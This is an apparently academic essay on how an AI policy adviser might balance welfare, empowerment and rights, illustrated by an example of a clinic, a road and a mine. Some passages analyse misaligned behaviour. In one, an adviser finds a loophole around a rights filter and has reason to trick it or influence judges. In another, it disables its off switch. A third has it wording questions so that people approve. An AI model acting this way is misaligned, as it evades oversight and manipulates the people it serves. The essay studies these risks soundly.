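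This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without a specific reward for any of them. But opening the door also let the human reach more cells, so an assistant with a simpler objective, such as maximizing the number of reachable cells, would probably have learned to do the same. The experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test the aggregation across people, and the grid offered an obvious list of goals. The 2026 paper adds no experiment and leaves large-scale tests to a follow-up.

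Maximizing one person's score on the older empowerment measure can reduce another person's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment. In 27 to 56 percent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do, it left the bystander with less control than a randomly acting assistant did. In some cases it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In others, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant did not move the box because freeing the bystander did not increase the user's empowerment.

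An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander even more often, in 49 to 96 percent of grids. The difference was largest when the assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. In that setting, the assistant that inferred goals disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of grids, compared with 27 percent for the one that maximized empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximizing one already accounted for them. The empowerment objective therefore did less harm here, but it was far from enough to protect someone the assistant wasn't trying to help.

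Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour whichever person had less power, which might protect a trapped bystander better, but nobody has tested it in these grids.

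### Options that matter

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also start from Sen's idea of capability but argue that more options are not enough. A voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without picking up a phone, but they call this a weak benefit because the new option is rarely important. A meaningful benefit must either improve a person's basic capabilities, such as health, or help her advance a life plan that she would endorse on reflection.

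London and Heidari also set two conditions that any acceptable action must meet:

- The person must still have at least one way to live above the minimum for every basic capability.
- For each of the best lives previously open to her, judged by her own values, a life at least as good must still be open.

If farming her family's land is central to Ana's plans and no other life open to her would be as good by her values, the mine fails the second condition. It fails whether one person gains from it or 17 do, because the conditions never offset one person's losses with another's gains. That is an advantage over the power measure in this case. But the second condition is so strict that, taken literally, it could also forbid a tax that put Ben's favourite life plan out of reach, unless his plan interfered with other people's basic entitlements.

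Applying these conditions requires knowing what Ana values, and Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to avoid needing that knowledge. They argue that London and Heidari's approach requires an AI system to have a deep understanding of meaning, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to draw up. London and Heidari offer their model as a vocabulary for designers, not for automation, and expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to having a machine enforce it.

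Designers could also use human power as a limit on a system that pursues another goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest forbidding actions that would reduce aggregate human power over the long run. This limit could still allow the mine if enough people like Ben gained from it. A separate limit for each person would block the mine, but it would also block most other policies, because almost every policy takes an option away from somebody.

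## Rights as constraints on what may be recommended

Heitzig and Potham's measure protects Ana's last choice only until enough other people gain from taking it away. A rights constraint holds however many people would gain from violating it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit how anyone may pursue a goal but aren't goals themselves.

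### One violation to prevent five

Suppose a mob will drive five families out of their homes unless the government evicts Ana first. An adviser told to minimize rights violations would recommend evicting her, because one forced removal is fewer than five. An adviser that treats the right as a constraint could not recommend evicting her. It would have to find another way to stop the mob, and if there were none, the five families would lose their homes. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes a similar case from Nozick, who thought that sacrificing a person uses them as a tool for other people's purposes, even when the goal is to minimize rights violations.

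Nozick argued that the reason not to evict Ana was never to keep the number of evictions low. He was answering the objection that if forced removal is bad enough to forbid, five removals should be worse than one. A person may accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When Ana loses her home to save five families from eviction, the benefit goes to other people.

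The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that even if this argument shows that Ana has no duty to sacrifice herself, Nozick still needs to show that others wrong her by imposing the sacrifice. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Rights could matter a great deal and still give way when the stakes are high enough. Nozick left room for an exception to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Such an exception would be risky in an AI adviser, because the adviser would use its own forecasts to decide whether a catastrophe was coming.

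The two designs also require different amounts of action. A system that minimizes rights violations has a reason to watch and control anyone who might commit one, while a system that treats rights as constraints can usually comply by doing nothing.

### What the constraint leaves undecided

A right against forced removal rules out the mine without any estimate of *k* or of Ana's loss, but it doesn't help an adviser choose between the clinic and the road. A longer list of rights can leave the adviser with nothing to recommend, just as holding every omitted good fixed can. Nozick's minimal state doesn't tax anyone, so if the government pays for the clinic and the road out of taxes, his full list of rights rules out all three programmes.

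With a shorter list, the adviser needs a second standard for the options that remain, and there are several proposals:

- Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, leave the goal to whoever operates the system. They give the example of a machine told to keep a house clean, which needs constraints because one way to succeed is to keep the inhabitants out.
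- Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, holds protected rights fixed and judges the rest by Pareto efficiency. This can't rank the clinic against the road either.
- Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, add up welfare, but require that nobody falls below a floor. The sum needs an exchange rate again.

Designers must also decide what would lift the constraint. Ana can waive her right, so if she sells her home for the 12,000 dollars a year she would demand, nobody has forced her out. In one chapter, Nozick also lets people cross a boundary without consent if they fully compensate the person affected. Lawyers call this a liability rule, and they call a rule that requires consent a property rule. Under a liability rule, the mine could go ahead if Ben actually paid Ana the 4,000 dollars a year considered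 earlier. In a companion paper, Perrier defines a "non-fungible" right as one for which no amount of goods would leave the holder exactly as well off. If Ana's right to her home is non-fungible, full compensation is impossible and only her consent can lift the constraint.

### The liberal paradox

Combining rights with even a very weak concern for people's preferences can produce a contradiction. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves this with an example about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that at most one person will read. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

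A social ranking that respects both men's liberty and their shared preferences has to include three judgements:

- Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, because that choice concerns only Lewd's reading and he wants to read.
- Nobody reading is better than Prude reading, because that choice concerns only Prude's reading and he doesn't want to.
- Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, because both men prefer it.

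The three judgements form a cycle, so each option is judged worse than another. Sen assumed only that at least two people each get to decide between one pair of options.

Nozick answered that rights settle some matters before society ranks the options that remain, so they are not part of the ranking. Lewd and Prude each decide what to read, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse. This avoids the contradiction, but an adviser must then sometimes leave everybody with an outcome they like less. The adviser therefore has to give up the premise, used in the LessWrong version of Harsanyi's theorem, that an AI should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

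Another answer is to let the two men trade. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. But Prude would rather break the promise, so somebody would have to check that he was reading, and that monitoring would also be illiberal. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even when rights take account of how each person understands the situation.

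The paradox arises only when people care about each other's private conduct, so it doesn't affect Ana and Ben when they compare a clinic with a road. An adviser that learned people's preferences about their neighbours' religion or sex lives would soon encounter it. Designers could remove such preferences first, as they could a sadist's, but they would have to decide which ones.

### How much risk of a violation to accept

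Builders sometimes die in accidents, so an adviser that refused any chance of causing a death could not recommend building a road or a clinic. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want the acceptable risk to be extremely low but above zero. For comparison, they note that Americans tolerate about 1.3 traffic deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles.

The threshold also needs a unit, such as each person or each policy. Suppose a national road programme exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each. The programme would meet a limit of one in 100,000 per person, but it would kill about ten people. A limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that a policy kills anyone would forbid it. But an adviser that made 10,000 separate recommendations, each at that limit, would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one death. The adviser could also get a dangerous plan past the limit by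 splitting the plan into smaller ones.

Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving the system a penalty for violations as well as blocking plans above the threshold. If *R* is the largest reward the system could ever earn and *p* is the risk designers will tolerate, the penalty is

penalty = *R* / *p*.

A plan with a chance *q* of violating the right then has an expected penalty of *q* · *R*/*p*, which exceeds any reward once *q* is greater than *p*. If designers set *p* at 1 in 10,000, the penalty for a violation is 10,000 times the largest reward. The paper describes *p* as the probability with which the system should *respect* the right, but that can't be correct, because with *p* at 0.9999 the penalty would be about the same size as the largest reward, and the system would accept almost any risk if the reward was high enough.

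A penalty alone also lets a system trade one rights violation against others. A system that adds up its penalties over time would violate one right now to avoid violating five later, which Nozick's constraint forbids. The formula also needs a maximum reward, which some goals don't have. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. Designers could cap the reward by scoring 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99. But the system would then choose a 50 percent chance of 100 descendants, worth 45, over a 25 percent chance of 1,000, worth about 25, though the owner might prefer the second option.

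### Letting courts define the rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky base the rights in their proposal on law instead of moral philosophy. They want all civilian AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference and include the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. An international convention would list the rights, and courts or a specialized agency would interpret them. A plan complies if those courts or that agency would judge that it does.

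Developers can train an AI system to predict how a court would rule on an action before the system takes it. The system could learn from statutes, feedback and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to supply most of the training data and courts to handle only a small minority of cases. A system unsure of the verdict should choose an option that is clearly permitted, or ask a person.

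They chose negative rights mainly because governments already agree on many of them, even if for different reasons. They argue that even authoritarian governments wouldn't want machines violating rights in their streets. That is plausible for a robot acting on its own, but less so for a policy adviser. A government that wants Ana's land may welcome a recommendation to evict her.

Negative rights also permit the adviser to allow serious harm. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain Nozick's view with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another. He may not kill, but he isn't required to save the others, so he faces no dilemma. Similarly, if the adviser recommends no programme and Ana dies of an illness the clinic would have treated, the adviser has respected all her negative rights.

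Adding positive rights, such as a right to health care, would count her death against the adviser. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave these out because it makes no sense to require every AI system to provide health care, which is naturally the state's duty. But their reason mostly doesn't apply to a policy adviser, which works for the state.

Positive rights bring more conflicts, though. If the only site for the clinic belongs to Ben and he won't sell, Ana's right to health care conflicts with his right to property. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that courts treat most human rights as qualified, which means a court can limit one after weighing it against other rights and the public interest. A few, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope AI systems could learn to imitate this weighing.

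The right against forced removal is usually qualified, since many governments can compel people to sell their homes for public projects. A court might therefore approve the mine if the public benefit were large enough. An AI system can exclude the mine without weighing Ana's loss against other people's gains only if its designers make her right absolute or write every exception in advance.

### Harmful plans that the wording permits

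A right that works well against human officials may fail against a machine that searches for ways around it. If the adviser may not recommend removing anyone from her home by force, it could still recommend a version of the mine that leaves Ana's house standing but cuts off her road and has blasting at night. Ana then leaves, though nobody has removed her by force. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, because the machine picks the permitted plan most similar to the forbidden one.

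Small errors in recognizing violations matter much more under such a search. Suppose an adviser drafts ten million versions of the mine, half of them violate somebody's rights, and a filter misses one in a thousand of those. About 5,000 violations get through. If violating rights makes a mine much more profitable, the highest-scoring version will probably be one of these 5,000, even though they make up only 0.1 percent of the versions that pass.

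Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend stating constraints as general values instead of narrow technical rules, and making them part of the system's objective. If a separate filter enforces the constraints, a system whose objective favors the mine has an incentive to trick the filter. Broad wording could cover the night blasting, since a court might find that it interferes with Ana's home. But it also gives judges more discretion, and the system could try to influence them.

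They consider this one of the main open problems with their proposal, and suggest an approach that deserves testing. The system would submit each plan with a prediction of its consequences, and a random draw would decide whether anyone carried it out. If they did, officials would check the prediction against what happened. If they didn't, a later and better-equipped court would judge the plan from the prediction, and the plan could not have influenced the judges. This check discourages false predictions only about consequences that officials can observe, so a prediction that omitted Ana's sleepless nights might pass.

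### Counting violations

Respect for rights, like welfare, can be hard to measure, even though some violations, such as evictions, leave a record. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that researchers had relied for decades on misleading measures of government abuses such as torture and political killings. These standard measures, based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, showed almost no improvement over 35 years.

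Fariss thought the monitors had become stricter. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. In the early 1970s, for example, Amnesty didn't document the disappearances of government opponents in Guatemala, because it was concentrating on political prisoners. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously put in a less serious category.

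To correct for this, Fariss built a statistical model in which the standard behind the annual reports could change from year to year. He used records of extreme events, such as genocides and mass killings, as a fixed baseline. Researchers update these records when new evidence appears. His estimates, which cover 1949 to 2010, show that respect for rights improved. They also reverse a puzzling finding that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture had worse records.

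The political scientists David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the standard measures, and Mikhail Filippov objected that the model relies too heavily on rare mass killings. They replaced its data on lesser violations with random numbers and got the same upward trend. Fariss replied that the two had provided little evidence against either the improvement or the change in standards. Their objection weakens the claim that everyday abuses such as torture have declined, since fewer genocides needn't mean fewer beatings in police cells. But it doesn't account for the court's statement that its standard was rising.

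The dispute is most damaging to an adviser that minimizes recorded violations. It could improve its score by recommending that the government expel monitors, and it would count a country that let in more monitors as getting worse. A constraint is simpler to check because the adviser has to determine only whether this particular plan would force Ana out. But the constraint still depends on a standard that can change, so a system trained on old judgments could approve treatment that the same court would now call torture.

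### A floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, limit harm without a list of rights. They represent each person's preferences as a set of weights on features of the options, such as the years of life a kidney patient would gain. They then measure how much a system's choices favour each feature compared with choosing at random. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding measurement and adding up the results gives person *n*'s welfare, *Uₙ*, which is zero if the system does no better for them than random choice. The system maximizes

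sum over *n* of *wₙ* · *Uₙ*, subject to *Uₙ* ≥ *bₙ* for every person,

where *wₙ* is the person's weight in the total and *bₙ* is their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which people held up by their floors get extra weight. Designers can therefore see exactly how much extra influence the protection gives each person.

Researchers tested methods of combining preferences on people's choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Maximizing total welfare without floors left some of those people worse off than random choice would have, and so did the usual method of training on everyone's pooled answers. A floor on each person's welfare kept everyone at or above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most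 of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Anyone who wants higher total welfare therefore has a reason to leave those people out of the data.

These floors protect less than a right does. Each applies to a person's average welfare over all the system's choices, so the system could evict Ana once if it served her well often enough elsewhere. The method can set floors for groups too, but a group's floor could still be met if Ana lost her home, as long as her neighbours gained. Because only the amount of welfare matters, paying Ana enough would make a forced eviction acceptable, as under a liability rule.

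A floor stated in utility also needs a utility scale, although some floors need less of one than others. In the numbers derived earlier from gambles, the clinic is worth 1 to Ana and the mine −9, while the road is worth 2 to Ben. Having no programme scores 0 for both. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten fits her choices equally well, but changes some of the results:

| Rule | With Ana's original numbers | With Ana's numbers times ten |
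|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fall below 0 | Excludes the mine | Excludes the mine |
| Nobody may lose more than 5 percent of their own best possible gain | Excludes the mine | Excludes the mine |
| Nobody may fall below −10 | Allows the mine | Excludes the mine |
| Choose the clinic or the road by total welfare | Road | Clinic |

The first two rules compare Ana only with herself, so they exclude the mine whatever unit the adviser uses. They are also very strict. A floor at zero would forbid the clinic if Ben paid even a small tax towards it and got nothing in return. A common floor such as −10 can permit small losses, but it requires a common unit, as does the sum used to choose between the clinic and the road.

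The floors also protect only the preferences the system has inferred. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their basic model on choices it hadn't seen, it predicted 74.5 percent correctly for chatbot answers and 60.1 percent for trolley problems, where guessing would get half right. If the system is wrong about what Ana wants, she can fall well below her floor even though the system calculates that she is above it.

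## Welfare as something the system must infer

An adviser told to maximize welfare itself depends on the same kind of inference as those floors. It never observes the welfare *W* that a programme *x* would produce. It has records, survey answers and whatever people tell it, and from these it calculates an average over the possibilities:

*Ŵ*(*x*) = E[*W*(*x*) | evidence].

The system then recommends the programme with the highest estimated welfare, *Ŵ*. Because this estimate is calculated from measurable things and can be wrong, the system will tend to pick programmes whose *Ŵ* overstates their true welfare, just as choosing schools by one year's exam results tends to favour lucky ones. A system that started from exactly the right probabilities would already have corrected for luck, but nobody can check those probabilities against welfare. On this argument, designers who choose welfare as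 the target are still choosing a proxy, though a more elaborate one.

The usual reply is that the two systems treat new evidence differently. Suppose survey scores rise because a publicity campaign has lowered people's expectations. An adviser told to maximize the scores has succeeded, but one told to maximize welfare can learn about the campaign, treat the scores as weaker evidence, lower its estimate of welfare and ask people more questions.

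This reply works only while the adviser can still learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that can't learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it had been given the average of the possible objectives. An adviser in that position is maximizing a fixed proxy, despite its uncertainty.

### How an assistance game works

AI researchers formalize the reply as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's objective but only the person knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes the reward as *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are what the human and the robot do, and *θ* stands for what the human cares about. Each round goes as follows:

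1. The machine starts with a probability for each possible *θ*.
2. The person does or says something.
3. The machine updates its probabilities, using a model of how people with each *θ* behave.
4. The machine acts, and both players receive the reward that the true *θ* assigns to the result.

For example, suppose the adviser thinks it equally likely that Ana cares a lot about her health or only a little. If people who care a lot book a check-up 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, then seeing Ana book one raises the adviser's probability that she cares a lot from 50 to 80 percent. Because Ana and the adviser share a reward, she also has a reason to behave in ways that are easy to interpret.

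The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a small assistance game about deferring. Suppose the adviser wants to put the clinic in the field beside Ana's house. It gives a 60 percent chance that this would be worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that she needs the field so badly that it would be worth −5. It has three options:

| | If the clinic is worth 10 to her (60%) | If it is worth −5 (40%) | Expected value |
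|---|---|---|---|
| Build without asking | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Drop the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let Ana veto it | 10 | 0 | **6** |

Deferring is worth 2 more than building at once, because Ana stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. In general, if the person always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the next-best option is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) },

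where *U* is the plan's value to the person. Here that is the smaller of 6 and 2. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the plan might be either good or bad.

A system with a fixed objective would build the clinic without asking. If its designers set the clinic's value at 4, a 40 percent chance of a veto lowers the value of asking to 2.4. The system would also build without asking if it were unsure of the clinic's value but modeled Ana's veto as a random event, like a power cut. A veto is useful to the adviser only because it carries information about what the clinic is worth to her.

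The game also assumes that somebody knows the objective. Ana may know what the clinic is worth to her, but neither she nor Ben knows how to weigh her gain against his. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. But it too deals with one human who has private preferences, whereas the members of a society disagree about the reward.

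### Preferences or mistakes

An adviser can learn from Ana's behaviour only if it has some idea of how often and in what ways she makes mistakes. Suppose she has skipped three check-ups. She may dislike check-ups and have sensibly decided to skip them, or she may want them and keep forgetting. An adviser that accepts the first explanation will leave her alone, while one that accepts the second will send reminders.

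Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*). For any *R* at all, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. Three explanations fit everything Ana ever does:

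- She wants precisely what she does at each moment, and always chooses well.
- She wants the opposite, and always chooses as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.

The proof holds even if the observer can predict Ana perfectly in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour and the same three explanations cover them.

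Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three odd explanations above are among the shortest because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of Ana's wants and biases has to describe both. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any realistic account also gives another account that is almost as short and fits just as well. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short, but nobody has a neutral reason to use that language.

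No sensible designer will worry that Ana hates everything she chooses. People agree surprisingly often about when somebody is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that don't come from observation. A language model has probably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, which makes the theorem less alarming in practice. But somebody still has to supply the assumptions, and the ones people share least, such as whether the poor spend their money foolishly, matter a great deal to policy.

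Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the older ambiguity about units because multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change what the person prefers. This is right for an assistant to one person. But an adviser to both Ana and Ben must weigh gains to one against losses to the other, and it can't do that without knowing how the units of their reward functions compare.

### Deference fades with confidence

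Whether an adviser should defer to people also depends on how often they make mistakes. The next table repeats the clinic example at three levels of confidence that the clinic is worth 10 to Ana rather than −5. The last column gives the mistake rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile.

| Confidence that the clinic is good for her | Build without asking | Let Ana decide, if she is never wrong | Let Ana decide, if she is wrong 10% of the time | Defer only if she is wrong less often than |
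|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9 | 8.05 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.5% |

If the adviser is 60 percent confident, it should let Ana decide even if she is sometimes wrong. If it is 90 percent confident and thinks she is wrong one time in ten, it expects to do better by deciding without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes desirable, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. But since behaviour doesn't reveal how often Ana is mistaken, whether the adviser listens to her may depend on what its designers assumed about her competence.

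The table uses the adviser's confidence, which may be misplaced. If the clinic is worth −5 to Ana, an adviser that is 99 percent sure of the opposite will build it and leave her 5 worse off. If she had decided herself, she would have lost only 0.5 on average, even with her mistakes.

More evidence can make such an error worse. Suppose the adviser's model assumes Ana cares only about her income, health and travel time. She refuses the clinic because her parents are buried in the field. No combination of those three concerns would make her refusal sensible, so the system will be certain she is mistaken, even if it is quite uncertain how much she values her health. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that in its model, a robot will disobey even a person's first order if that order isn't the best one under any of the preferences the robot considers possible.

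*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a human and a machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an AI adviser might detect an outbreak in hospital data but be unable to explain it to a minister in time. Given what he knows, the minister would sensibly cancel the emergency clinic, so a system that optimizes only the outcome would have a reason to stop him from doing so. AI policy advisers will often be in this position, since governments want them partly because they can read more than any official can.

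Another weakness is that the adviser chooses how to word the question. An unsure adviser gains nothing by tricking Ana into approving everything, because asking her would then be worth only 4, the same as not asking. But if the adviser is 99 percent confident and Ana is wrong a tenth of the time, tricking her raises the value of asking from 8.9 to 9.85. A confident adviser therefore has a reason to word the question so that Ana says yes, and her answer would be recorded as agreement.

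*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes a slower version, in which an assistant builds people's trust because trusting users are easier to help, until they approve things they would once have refused. A system might also change what people want, as a social media feed can. Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards, which would cover many such cases. But applying this definition requires knowing those standards, and the adviser is still trying to learn them.

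The game avoids part of this problem by assuming that the machine's reward is what the clinic is actually worth to Ana. In practice, no developer can base a reward directly on her welfare. A developer who trains the system on her approval instead is using a proxy again, and the system can influence that proxy.

### One exchange rate, two answers

An adviser that treats the exchange rate as uncertain meets a difficulty that one with a fixed rate never does. Suppose it gives a 70 percent chance that *k* is 1, so that Ana and Ben get the same welfare from the same proportional raise, and a 30 percent chance that *k* is 10, so that Ben gets ten times as much. On the logarithmic income curve, the totals are:

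| | Clinic | Road | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In Ana's unit** | | | |
| If *k* = 1 (70%) | 0.058 | 0.020 | −0.261 |
| If *k* = 10 (30%) | 0.058 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| Expected total | 0.058 | **0.073** | −0.004 |
| **In Ben's unit** | | | |
| If *k* = 1 (70%) | 0.058 | 0.020 | −0.261 |
| If *k* = 10 (30%) | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Expected total | **0.043** | 0.020 | −0.165 |

The road ranks higher if the adviser measures welfare in Ana's unit, and the clinic ranks higher if the adviser uses Ben's, even though the programmes, people and probabilities are the same.

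If *k* were known, the unit wouldn't matter, because the clinic is best at *k* = 1 and the mine is best at *k* = 10 in either unit. The unit matters when the adviser averages across the two cases. If Ana's unit stays fixed, *k* = 10 means that Ben's gains are very large, whereas if Ben's stays fixed, it means that Ana's gains and losses are very small. Every number in the *k* = 10 row is therefore ten times larger in the upper half of the table, which gives that case ten times as much influence on the average.

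This is a version of the two-envelope problem. Someone hands you one of two envelopes and says one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains *x* dollars, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is that *x* stands for a different amount in each case. If the envelopes hold 10 and 20 dollars, you gain 10 by swapping when you have the smaller amount and lose 10 when you have the larger, so swapping makes no difference on average. Counting in dollars solves the puzzle because a dollar is the same in both cases. Welfare has no such unit, because the adviser doesn't know whether Ana's unit is the same size in both cases.

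One response is to use the unit of whichever person's welfare is better understood. If the adviser knows how much Ana's life matters to her and is unsure only about Ben, it would use Ana's unit, which favors the road. People who compare human and animal welfare sometimes argue for human units in this way, because humans know their own experiences directly. The argument helps less with two strangers, and an operator who wants the road can always claim that Ben's welfare is the less understood.

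Another is to average *k* on a logarithmic scale. The result, 10^0.3, is about 2, which is below 2.94, so the clinic wins in either unit. This treats Ana and Ben symmetrically, but it is hard to justify as an expected value of anything. It also fails if there is any chance that *k* is zero, because the average is then zero too.

A designer could instead give both hypotheses equal stakes by rescaling the totals under each so that the worst programme scores 0 and the best scores 1. The clinic then narrowly beats the road, 0.70 to 0.69. If the government drops the mine, though, the clinic's lead widens to 0.70 against 0.30. The margin depends on an option that perhaps nobody intends to choose, as it did when the adviser rescaled each person's numbers.

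Sen's partial comparability accepts only conclusions that hold across the whole range, without averaging. No conclusion holds from 1 to 10, so the adviser has to hand the decision back. This seems the most honest of the responses when nobody can defend a unit, though it gives no recommendation.

The choice of unit also affects whether the adviser should learn more before acting. Suppose a study could discover the true *k*, but the delay would lower Ana's welfare by 0.05 in her unit, about as much as a 5 percent cut in income would. In that unit, the knowledge is worth 0.146, so the adviser should wait for the study. In Ben's unit, the knowledge is worth 0.016 and the delay loses 0.037, so the adviser should act without it. Anyone who replies that an uncertain system will ask before acting must therefore solve the unit problem too.

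### Richer models of value

Spizzirri thinks assistance games make a deeper mistake than getting the probabilities wrong, because they assume people have a utility function even when the system is unsure which one. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the system is looking for weights that don't exist. Leaving the options unranked only delays the problem, as it does with a dashboard of indicators.

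Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and Spizzirri moves too quickly from it to the conclusion that the utility function is false. But he correctly points out that assistance games fix the list of things *θ* could be. The adviser revises its beliefs about *θ* but never revises that list, which is why Ana's parents' graves were missing from it. Spizzirri's remedy is a specification that people can keep revising, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one.

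In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose changing how AI systems represent values. They object to using preferences for two main reasons. A preference ranking mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, so someone who puts career before family looks the same whether she is ambitious or her relatives are pushing her. It also leaves out people's reasons, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argued, and this matters most when groups disagree. If one group ranks free speech above moderation because it believes open debate finds the truth, and another ranks moderation first to protect people's dignity, a system that has only the rankings can't distinguish their argument from a difference in taste.

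They are also dissatisfied with writing values down in ordinary language and trusting a language model to interpret them, because such a system can end up following slogans, and vague principles need patching whenever a new case comes up. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

They instead propose "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure, somewhat as a grammar limits which sentences are possible without determining what anyone should write. Such a model should separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared norms as well as individual ones, and record justifications so that a system can apply them to new situations. In one example, a person asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant infers that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. An adviser with a model like this might have asked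 Ana what the field meant to her.

They have a good argument that some such model is unavoidable. A system could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so it must choose a few, and it can't choose well without a theory of what people might value. For instance, to find out whether someone cares about integrity, it has to know that asking about a conflict between honesty and kindness would be revealing. Together with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this suggests that designers have to make assumptions and can choose only whether to state them.

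Stating them is also risky, because an operator who wants the mine could classify Ana's attachment to her home as a passing want. Thick models also don't supply *k*, since knowing why Ana values the clinic and Ben values the road doesn't show whose reason carries more weight. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

### Instructions as evidence

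One of their examples of values written as text is OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version on October 29, 2026, models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An instruction is then evidence about a goal, as in an assistance game, but it is unusually strong evidence that a model shouldn't lightly dismiss.

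*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which the Spec criticizes models that follow only the literal words or seek immediate approval. The passage also criticizes a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what a future society should choose. A model may predict that a user will regret an angry email and say so, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as a decision the user has already made.

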